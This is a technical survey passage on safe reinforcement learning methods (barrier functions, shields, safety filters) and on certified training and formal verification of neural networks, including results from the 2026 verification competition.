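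To protect a learned policy, a filter solves a small optimization problem at every control step:

minimize ½‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The answer is the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. A formula gives it directly when there is a single inequality and no limits on u.

For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the gap to the car in front, v is the follower's speed and τ is the minimum time gap. Suppose τ is 2 seconds, α(h) is 0.5h, the follower drives at 20 metres per second and the car in front at 15. Then ḣ = 15 − 20 − 2u, where u is the follower's acceleration. At a gap of 50 metres, h is 10 and the inequality reduces to u ≤ 0, so the follower may not accelerate. At 44 metres, h is 4 and u may be at most −1.5. The filter then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared if the policy's braking is gentler than that,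 and does not change harder braking.

Limits on braking can invalidate a barrier function. If the gap is 40 metres and the car in front has stopped, the inequality requires braking at 10 metres per second squared. A car that can manage only 5 has no permitted action, so this h is not a control barrier function for it. Ames and colleagues describe a remedy that defines h as the smallest safety margin the system would reach if it now began a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking. The filter also needs the gradient of this h, and calculating it numerically becomes computationally demanding as the number of dimensions grows.

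### Lyapunov-based methods

Lyapunov-based methods are weaker than a shield because they still limit only expected cost, but they aim to keep every policy within that limit during training. They turn the limit on a whole episode into a condition on each decision. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) starts from a policy that meets the limit d and has an expected discounted cost of D. Each decision of the new policy may raise expected future cost by at most (1 − γ)(d − D). If d is 25, D is 15 and γ is 0.99, the allowance is 0.1 per step, and its discounted total is 10, which equals d − D.

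The guarantee requires exact cost estimates, but Sikchi and colleagues use a neural network's predictions instead. They trained on 12 Safety Gym tasks and measured the share of policies that broke the limit during training. With their method, the share was 4% or less in 11 tasks and 34% in the other. It ranged from 0% to 89% for CPO and from 34% to 90% for PPO with a multiplier. Their method earned less reward than PPO with a multiplier in eight of the 12 tasks.

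### What a typical project lacks

Pranger and Könighofer, who develop the shield-building program Tempest, write that reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of shields, which they attribute to problems with software and modelling. Tempest was the only tool they knew of for probabilistic environments, and it ran mainly from the command line, while most reinforcement learning researchers work in Python. Their new library lets researchers connect to Tempest with a few lines of Python. If software was the main obstacle, shielding should now become more common, but the library dates from June 2026, so it is too early to tell.

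The model is the harder obstacle. Users must write it in a specialized language that many practitioners do not know, and must decide which details of the environment matter for safety. A simulator cannot replace the model because it produces one possible outcome at a time, and a shield requires a description of all of them. Many projects use reinforcement learning because nobody has such a description.

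A barrier function needs a formula for the safe set. Stopping distance gives one for a car on a straight road, but there is no similarly simple formula for a humanoid that works beside people.

Both methods also require the current state. Pranger and Könighofer have users supply a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. This is simple when the observation contains coordinates. For camera images, the function is usually another neural network, and an error in it can make the shield fail. If the braking car's sensor reads 41 metres when the real distance is 39, the shield accepts a state from which the car cannot stop. The submarine's shield avoided this problem because it read depth and oxygen directly from the simulator.

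### Learned substitutes and the premises they break

Researchers have replaced each missing component with something an agent can learn. A learned barrier is a neural network trained to satisfy the barrier inequality. The theorem requires the inequality to hold in every state, but training enforces it only at sampled states. Networks built from rectified linear units, the most common kind, also have kinks where h has no derivative, so the usual form of the condition does not apply there. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) checks the trained network against a condition that works at the kinks. A successful check restores the guarantee, but checking brings back the original requirements. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most such methods assume full knowledge of the system and depend on solvers that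 scale poorly to deep networks.

A learned safety critic estimates how much harm will follow an action. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, define the ideal value Q as the worst harm at any future moment if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible. Harm is positive when the system violates a limit and otherwise zero or negative, so an action is safe if Q ≤ 0. The exact value satisfies

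Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min Q(s′, a′)}

where h now measures present harm, s′ is the next state and the minimum is over the next action a′. The network instead learns a discounted version of this equation, which is easier to fit but has a different solution. Suppose harm is −1 until an unavoidable crash, when it becomes +1, and the discount is 0.99. The discounted value k steps before the crash is 2 × 0.99ᵏ − 1, which is negative once k reaches 69. Even a perfectly trained critic would then accept an action that makes a crash unavoidable 69 steps later. The network's own errors add to this, and Zhang, Singh and colleagues therefore call its output a practical estimate instead of a formal certificate.

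The equation also assumes that an action always has the same result. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) points out that most learned critics make this assumption too, although real robots face noise, and that these critics' scores do not correspond to actual probabilities of staying safe.

FAITH replaces the filter's optimization with a second network that outputs a corrected action. Training penalizes actions that the critic rejects, but the network can still output them. The premise that every executed action satisfies the constraint therefore no longer holds.

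Other methods predict only the immediate effect of an action. Safety Layer, part of the driving toolkit *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), learns to predict how the next action will change cost and corrects the action if the predicted cost is too high. The prediction may be wrong, and it doesn't account for whether the agent can still avoid harm from the next state. Even a perfect one-step predictor would let the braking car hold its speed at 50 metres, because the car would not hit anything within the next second.

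A shield can also use a learned model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from the agent's experience and updates the shield during training. Early in training, when the agent is least competent, the model is based on little data and may omit outcomes that can occur in the environment.

### Violations and running costs

Pranger and Könighofer compared PPO with and without a shield in two small grid worlds, averaging over five runs. In one, the agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava. With the shield's risk threshold set to 1% or 0.1%, the agent had only a few accidents and earned high reward early. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other world, an adversary patrolled the grid. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the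 unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably. The program computed all risks once, before training, so the shield only had to look up stored values at each step.

Shields with learned parts also seem to add little computing time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tested learned safety critics for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds and found similar training times for all the methods it compared. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) studied robots whose physical properties vary. Its shielded agents had lower cost rates during training than the alternatives, and the shield increased execution time modestly.

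FAITH scales a learned filter to a simulated 29-joint humanoid that walks while avoiding protected regions. With the filter, the robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without one. The filter needs only one pass through a network per step. When a strong push made a fall unavoidable, the robot fell away from the person it was protecting. But it still failed once in 2,000 times, and the filter's critic learns from stored unsafe experiences during training. A shield built from a correct model needs no such experiences, which matters most when the robot trains on real equipment.

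Results also tend to weaken as problems grow. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that its algorithm converges to the best safe policy in deterministic problems with finitely many states. The algorithm had no safety violations on low-dimensional tasks, but it had some on high-dimensional ones, though fewer than other methods.

### A formal filter around an unverified policy

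Defenders of formal methods can reply that nobody needs to verify the policy, because a correct filter keeps the agent safe however large the network inside it is and whatever it has learned. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) answers the common objection that filters reduce performance. It proves that an agent trained and deployed inside a perfect filter never violates the constraint, and that an optimal policy for the filtered environment earns as much reward as the best safe policy. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems also converges inside the filter. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the filtered agents committed no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

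A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest safe set. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every episode starts inside the set, and that the environment's rules do not change. A designer who knows only a smaller controlled invariant set can still use it to guarantee safety, but that filter may exclude the best policy.

The designer can sometimes avoid computing the whole set in advance. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a filter that checks each proposed input in real time and changes it if necessary. Predictive filters use a model to look for a safe continuation from the current state, so they do not need the table of 10¹² states, but they must compute at every step. The paper also notes that many practical demonstrations of safety methods used small or nearly linear systems, operated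 well away from their physical limits.

The reply is therefore strongest where engineers already have a good model. For the braking car, the filter is a single comparison between distance and stopping distance, which takes the same computation whether the policy has a thousand weights or a billion. FAITH had no comparable formula for the humanoid, so its filter had to learn from data which actions were safe.

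## Verified training: why loose bounds replaced tight ones

A safety filter that uses a camera is only as reliable as the neural network that interprets the images, so a safety proof has to cover that network too. Such proofs rarely succeed on a network trained only for accuracy. Verified training, also called certified training, therefore builds a verifier's bounds into the training procedure so that the network learns weights that make proofs easier.

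Around 2018, researchers began to replace tight bounds, which need a lot of computing, with the loosest and fastest bound available. To their surprise, the resulting networks were provably robust on more images. By 2023, many no longer trained on a true upper bound and instead checked the finished network. This second change required more computing, so the reason for it cannot have been to save effort.

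### Training on an upper bound

Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct label. Robust training aims to lower the worst-case loss, the largest loss that any permitted change to the image can cause:

minimize the average of max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, f the network, y the correct label and ε the size of the permitted change. Finding the maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, so practical methods estimate it. A PGD attack finds one harmful image, and the loss on that image, L_adv, can be no larger than the worst case. A sound but incomplete verifier gives a second number, L_ver, that can be no smaller:

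L_adv ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_ver

Training on L_ver therefore lowers a ceiling on the worst case, which training on L_adv does not.

Suppose a network has two classes and gives an unaltered image a score of 3.5 for the correct class and 1.5 for its rival. The usual loss is ln(1 + e^(1.5 − 3.5)), about 0.13. A verifier shows that, under any permitted change, the correct class scores between 2 and 5 and the rival between 0 and 3. L_ver combines the lowest score of the correct class with the highest score of the rival, which gives ln(1 + e^(3 − 2)), about 1.31. The true worst-case loss cannot exceed this value, but it may be lower, because the two scores may not occur on the same image.

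### Two bounds on one subtraction

The fastest way to get such score ranges is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, turned into a practical training method. IBP describes each neuron by the centre and the radius of an interval. A layer with weights W and biases b changes them as follows:

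new centre = W · centre + b

new radius = |W| · radius

The bars mean that every weight counts as positive, so uncertainty from different inputs always adds up and never cancels.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) uses a tiny network to show that interval bound propagation (IBP) ignores how neurons depend on each other. The network's input x can be anything from −1 to 1. Two neurons each compute x + 1, and the output is the second neuron minus the first, which is always 0. IBP records only that each neuron lies between 0 and 2, so its bound on the output is [−2, 2]. This bound allows for one neuron being 0 while the other is 2, which is impossible because both are computed from the same x.

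A linear relaxation keeps the formula x + 1 for each neuron. Subtracting one formula from the other gives exactly 0.

Real networks are harder to bound because each neuron passes its result through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. If a neuron's input z can have either sign, no single line describes the output, so a linear relaxation encloses it between two lines. CROWN, a widely used relaxation from 2018, uses 0 as the lower line if the range of z extends at least as far below zero as above it, and z otherwise. To bound a neuron deep in the network, CROWN substitutes these lines back through every earlier layer to the input, and it repeats this for all the neurons in each layer.

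### What each bound costs

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) calculates how computing time grows with the size of the network. For a network with L layers of n neurons, CROWN takes about L × n times as long as computing the network's output once. With seven layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 7,000 times, ignoring constant factors. IBP takes about twice as long as computing the output once, whatever the size of the network.

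Their own method, CROWN-IBP, is a compromise that uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and traces linear bounds back only from the final scores. The extra computation is then proportional to the number of classes, which is 10 for both standard image sets in their experiments, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

Gowal and colleagues timed the training of a small MNIST network on one graphics processor. Each pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Training against seven-step PGD attacks took 8.5 seconds, though it provides no upper bound. The convex adversarial polytope, a linear relaxation that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2018, took two minutes, even with a shortcut that estimates its bounds from random projections.

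The polytope's greater computational demands also limited the size of the networks. Gowal and colleagues could train the largest of their three networks with IBP but not with the polytope. They also used IBP to train a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy was only about 6% for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, but giving every image the same label would have scored 0.1%, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

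They argued that IBP's good results came partly from its speed, which allowed larger networks and more tuning. If speed were the only reason, tight bounds should do better than IBP when both are used to train the same network to completion.

### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues measured each bound's tightness on one MNIST network that had received only ordinary training. They recorded the share of images each method could certify as ε increased and used the area under that curve as the tightness score, so a higher score means a tighter bound. They then trained the same convolutional network from scratch with each bound, and used that bound again to certify the result at ε = 0.3, which lets every pixel change by up to 30% of its range.

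| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bound alone | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest bound, IBP, produced the network with the highest certified accuracy, and the tightest came second to last. Training used the same network for every bound, so network size cannot explain IBP's lead. Across six combinations of network and image set, IBP came first in five and was 0.7 percentage points behind in the sixth. CROWN ran out of memory on CIFAR-10. DeepZ gives the same bounds as the convex adversarial polytope without random projections, while hBox keeps a linear formula for neurons whose sign is certain and uses intervals for the rest.

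A theorem in the same paper shows that a perfect optimizer would never do worse with a strictly tighter bound, meaning one that certifies every image the looser bound certifies, on any network. The tighter bound certifies the looser bound's best network at least as well, so the best network for the tighter bound must be at least as good. hBox is provably tighter than IBP in this sense, yet it certified 3.1 points less. Training with hBox must therefore have failed to find an existing network that would have certified at least as well as the one trained with IBP.

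The theorem does not cover CROWN, because CROWN is tighter than IBP only on some networks. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP and then checked it at ε = 0.3, IBP certified 89.3% of the test images, CROWN 34.7%, and the convex adversarial polytope 2.2%. The tightness scores come from a network with ordinary training, and the ranking can reverse after IBP training.

The subtraction example suggests how training can adapt a network to intervals. IBP was inaccurate there because the output depended on two neurons cancelling. If the output were their sum, intervals would give the exact range, [0, 4]. Training on L_ver penalizes weights that make the intervals wide, so it favours networks that rely less on cancellation. Gowal and colleagues found that the remaining error was small. On their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, intervals certified 91.8% of the test images, and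 a computationally intensive solver that looks for exact answers raised this only to 91.9%.

### Jumps and curves in the training loss

Training uses the gradient to find the small change to the weights that lowers the loss fastest. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of a bound, besides tightness, that affect whether this works: continuity and sensitivity. A bound is continuous if it never jumps when a weight changes slightly. Its sensitivity is how complicated it is as a function of the weights.

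The subtraction network also illustrates continuity. If we replace the fixed 1 in both neurons with an adjustable weight w, each computes x + w. When w is 0.999, the neurons' inputs can be slightly negative, so hBox uses intervals and gives a lower bound of −1.999 on the output. When w reaches 1, the inputs can no longer be negative, hBox switches to exact formulas, and the bound jumps to 0. Below the jump the bound is −1 − w, so an optimizer raising the bound will make w smaller and move away from the point where the bound becomes exact. DeepZ's bound doesn't jump; it is about −0.001 at w = 0.999 and 0 at w = 1.

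CROWN's lower bound jumps when the method changes the line it uses to bound a ReLU from below. For example, if x ranges from −1 to 1, the true minimum of ReLU(x + w) + 1 is 1 for any w between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 at w = −0.01, but at w = 0.01 CROWN switches lines and the bound falls to 0.01. IBP gives the correct value of 1 in both cases.

To define sensitivity, the researchers shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ and write the final bound as a ratio of polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest power that can appear. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so the bound consists of straight pieces. For DeepZ and CROWN it can be as high as

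2 · 3^B · M^(B + 1)

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is 1 for a network with three layers of weights. With 100 neurons per layer, this comes to 60,000. The formula gives an upper limit, and a real network's bound may be much simpler. But in their experiments, gradient descent with DeepZ did get stuck at a poor solution that IBP avoided.

Each of the tighter bounds has at least one of these defects. hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is highly sensitive, and CROWN and the CROWN-IBP bound have both defects. This fits the results but does not prove that the defects caused them, since the bounds also differ in other ways.

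A further experiment isolates the effect of continuity better. The researchers deliberately loosened IBP's bounds by widening every interval before each ReLU. One version always extended both ends by 1.5. The others extended them by amounts that varied in jumps, up to 1.5, so their bounds were tighter than the smooth version's. With few jumps, the extra tightness helped, and certified accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.6%. As the jumps became more frequent, accuracy fell to 71.9% and then to 11.3%, about what a network would score by labelling every digit a 1. Tighter bounds therefore help training as long as the loss stays smooth enough.

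The researchers also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but none of the modified versions beat IBP. Removing the jumps from CROWN made it looser, and other repairs had similar side effects.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had conjectured instead that tight linear bounds restrict the network too much when ε is large. They trained a small MNIST network with a version of the polytope and gradually increased ε. When ε reached about 0.2, the weights in the second layer began to shrink, and the share of images without a proof started to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. The two explanations are compatible, because an optimizer that cannot find a good way to tighten the bounds can still tighten them by shrinking the weights.

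The paradox is weaker for small changes to the image. The polytope beat IBP in only one of the settings that Gowal and colleagues tested, CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255. In the same setting, CROWN-IBP reached 54.0% certified accuracy, against 44.1% for their IBP network. Part of that gap came from the checking method, because a solver that seeks exact answers certified 50.0% of images for the IBP network. It might also have certified more for the CROWN-IBP network. At 8/255, Zhang and colleagues got their best results by starting with the tighter bound and gradually shifting to pure IBP.

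That gradual shift also addresses a practical weakness of IBP. Intervals are extremely wide at the start of training, so designers have to start ε at zero and raise it slowly, and training can still fail. With one group of settings, Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks for changes of up to 8/255. The worst CROWN-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 23%, compared with 2% for the worst IBP network.

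IBP is as sound as CROWN, so replacing tight bounds with IBP did not weaken what a certificate means. Constrained Policy Optimization, by contrast, had weakened the guarantee itself. The switch to IBP risked only reducing the number of images the verifier could certify, and at large ε that number went up.

### Losses that no longer bound the worst case

IBP networks still perform badly on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a well-tuned one classifies 48.5% of unaltered test images correctly (its natural accuracy), while the same architecture reaches 91.3% with ordinary training. The intervals get wider at every layer, and keeping them narrow makes the network much less flexible.

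An early remedy was to add a PGD loss during training. Gowal's group had reported a certified accuracy of 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues wrote in a note that Gowal's group told them this result required the extra loss, and that the figure was 27.1% without it. Later methods made the mixture of losses explicit.

MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average of the two estimates:

L = α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv

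Setting α to 1 gives IBP, and setting it to 0 gives PGD training. Suppose L_ver is 3, L_adv is 0.5 and the true worst-case loss is 1.5. With α at 0.1, the training loss is 0.75, so it is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and a low value does not prove that the network is robust.

SABR (2023) gets a similar effect by placing a small box around an image that a PGD attack finds. If ε is 8/255 and the box is a tenth of the full size, the intervals start with a radius of 0.8/255 and stay much narrower through the network. TAPS (2023) instead splits the network, using intervals for the first part and a PGD search for the second. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the search underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel.

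All three methods rely on a complete verifier to certify the finished network, which takes far longer than computing intervals. The verifier's proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so it is as valid as one from IBP. However, the designer learns how many images have a proof only after training, when the verifier runs.

These methods also need more computation than IBP. Based on the 2018 timings, adding a seven-step PGD attack to IBP would roughly triple the training time, from 3.5 to about 10.5 seconds per pass. Researchers accepted the slower training and the long checks afterwards because the networks were more accurate.

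In principle, a verifier could check a network trained only with PGD, which would make the interval term unnecessary. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) tried this in *CTBENCH* with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and could not certify any of the first ten images for any of their PGD-trained networks. Ten images are a small sample, and even if 17% of images were certifiable for a given network, there would be about a 15% chance of finding none among ten.

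De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a verifier on PGD-trained networks, using the first 500 test images and allowing up to 600 seconds for each. The verifier certified 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and none at 8/255, although the 2/255 network had resisted strong attacks on 73% of the test set. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs with 200 classes, it certified 17.4% at 1/255, so PGD-trained networks can sometimes be certified. But on CIFAR-10, the interval term in the loss makes proofs possible, even when its weight is small.

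### How much of the progress came from tuning

Uneven tuning distorts comparisons between certified training methods, as it does in constrained reinforcement learning. Researchers also often copied older methods' results from earlier papers, which had used other verifiers and training schedules. Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one library with the same network architecture, the same verifier and a systematic search for good settings. They also corrected errors that only a close reading of the existing code would reveal. These errors were in how the code handled batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using averages over a group of images.

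Most methods improved, and the old ones often improved more. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from a published 52.9% to 56.0%, and MTL-IBP's rose from 63.2% to 64.4%. The newer method's lead shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4, which is still substantial. At 8/255, the lead shrank from 0.5 points to 0.1. After seven years of work, the best of these methods had almost the same certified accuracy at that radius as well-tuned IBP, although MTL-IBP classified 5.8 points more of the unaltered images correctly.

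This benchmark still judged each method by a single configuration, although giving up some natural accuracy can often increase certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on both measures. They ran 300 trials for each method and image set, and used fast incomplete verifiers to choose which networks to check fully.

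At a radius of 8/255, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared contributed to the overall front. IBP and CROWN-IBP were best for users who prioritized natural accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP were best for those who wanted more certificates, but the differences were modest. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP were on the front, and their advantage in natural accuracy was larger than earlier papers had suggested. SABR beat its best published results by more than a point on both measures. Because of undertuning, earlier papers had therefore overstated recent progress at large radii and understated it at small ones.

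Gowal and colleagues had started training with the ordinary loss and moved gradually towards the certified one. Later papers dropped this transition as unnecessary, which is one reason IBP and CROWN-IBP were undertuned. The settings that Kaulen and colleagues found with a search program included the transition, and with them the natural accuracy of CROWN-IBP at 2/255 was nearly six points higher than the best earlier result.

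They also tested the effect of choosing settings by their results on the test images, a habit that affects nearly all published figures. When they chose settings on separate validation images instead, every front they obtained was worse. The certificates for the test images remain valid, but the published figures overstate how many new images the same training method would certify.

### Learning from a teacher that nobody can certify

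The latest gains come from distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. PGD-trained networks have much better natural accuracy than certified ones, but they can be certified on almost no CIFAR-10 inputs. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses a PGD-trained network as the teacher. The student trains on a mixture of PGD and interval bounds, much as in MTL-IBP, with an added loss term that pulls its internal features towards the teacher's.

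On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, adding a teacher to the method raised natural accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy did not change measurably. De Palma suggests that the teacher helps more at 2/255 because it is more like the student at that radius.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher more simply. Its method, AD-CERT, keeps the formula of MTL-IBP but replaces L_adv with a term that measures how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the original. The teacher might assign a picture an 80% probability of being a cat and 15% of being a dog, which gives the student a finite target to match, whereas the ordinary loss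 keeps rewarding the student for more confidence without limit.

Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-Dist, using the same software and the same teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.2% certified accuracy and CC-Dist reached 59.8%. Most of that difference probably comes from tuning or the choice of teacher, because the settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma had measured 64.4% for CC-Dist with his own settings. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

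The table shows natural and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first six rows come from Mao and colleagues, the CC-Dist figures from De Palma, and the last two rows from Melis and colleagues. SortNet, the last entry, is a specialized architecture whose output can never change by more than its input does.

| Method | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
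| PGD training | 88.7% | about 0% | 78.7% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| TAPS | 74.4% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

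SortNet's lead at 8/255 suggests that the stall there may come from training ReLU networks with intervals rather than from certification itself. De Palma also suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius. SortNet does much worse at 2/255, so no known approach is best at both radii.

The loss in natural accuracy depends heavily on the radius. At 2/255, a user who chooses CC-Dist over PGD training loses about seven points of natural accuracy and gets a proof for 64% of the test images. At 8/255, the same choice lowers natural accuracy by more than 23 points, and the network misclassifies 45% of unaltered images. Training time does not explain why someone would refuse this trade, because IBP trains faster than PGD and has even lower natural accuracy.

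## Certifying a trained network by exact verification or random sampling

The certified training methods that do best at small radii rely on a complete verifier to prove robustness for each image after training. For some images, this takes too long to be practical. Randomized smoothing uses sampling instead, which requires many passes through the network per image and leaves a small chance of error. Lipschitz-bounded networks need only one pass, but designers must build them from a narrow range of components.

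### Why exact verification is hard

A fast exact verifier could also solve logic puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the solver looks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems in which Edoardo Manino turned 3-SAT puzzles into networks with one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable.

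One network of that size uses 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron for the clause above computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs could also be fractions, which have no meaning in the puzzle, so the other neurons compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable. This difference is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and the second output is the sum of these differences.

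The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Exact verification is hard because each ReLU has two states, either passing its input on or outputting 0. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But 100 undecided neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 10³⁰. Many actual problems are much easier than this worst case. Four of the competition's tools solved all 100 of Manino's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle.

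### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers avoid checking every combination by splitting the problem only where a cheap bound fails. Suppose a network computes

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and the verifier must prove that the output stays positive. Interval bounds put each neuron between 0 and 1, so the output could be as low as −0.5, which proves nothing. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. When x is positive, the second neuron is 0 and the lower bound rises to 0.5. The negative half gives the same bound, so the property holds.

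If a bound is too loose to settle a part, the verifier splits that part again, so a loose bound leads to more splitting but never to a false proof. After k rounds there can be 2ᵏ parts, but settling a part early removes all the parts that would have come from it. The search ends as soon as the verifier finds one real violation.

Verifiers can split the input range when there are few inputs. Images have thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, starts from CROWN's linear bounds and tightens them by adjusting their slopes. It also adds inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states. It computes the bounds on a graphics processor, which can handle many parts of the problem at once.

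### The 2026 verification competition

The organizers ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ten teams chose a machine with a graphics processor, and the others chose one with 64 processor cores. The main track had 3,373 problems with an average time limit of 141 seconds.

Some tools also depend on licensed software. Three of the four highest-placed teams listed a licence for Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. The other tool, PyRAT, is closed source, though researchers can get a free academic licence.

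A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, while "unknown" or a timeout scored nothing. A tool that guesses must therefore be right more than 93.75% of the time to gain from it. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. Its success varied greatly between problem sets:

| Problem set | Weights in each network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
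|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| Certified training | not listed | 60 | 63.3% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Verifiers have improved a lot on the collision-avoidance problems. When researchers first posed these problems, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within about two minutes each.

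A network with more weights is not necessarily harder to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformer problems allow every pixel to change by 1/255, and their designers had removed the easy cases.

The competition also gives some evidence about how much work it takes to build and use a verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no wrong answers. Writing a competitive verifier no longer requires years of work by a specialist team, although users still have to configure it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, tries a PGD attack and then CROWN bounds without splitting. It solved 46% of the problems, which suggests what a non-expert could achieve with little effort.

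### Wrong answers and missing ones

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. On 1,080 sentence-classification problems, NeuralSAT got 963 right and 86 wrong, which gave it −3,270 points and a score of zero for that set. Another tool, Agate, made 955 errors, many of them because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

False proofs can also go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 77 extra proofs could be correct or mistaken. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

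Timeouts are the larger problem for certified training. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, which mixes interval bounds with PGD attacks, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds, using about 830 machine-hours without producing an answer. For the competition, he chose 60 of the tasks and deliberately included many hard ones, so the 63.3% in the table understates how often verification succeeds on an ordinary test image.

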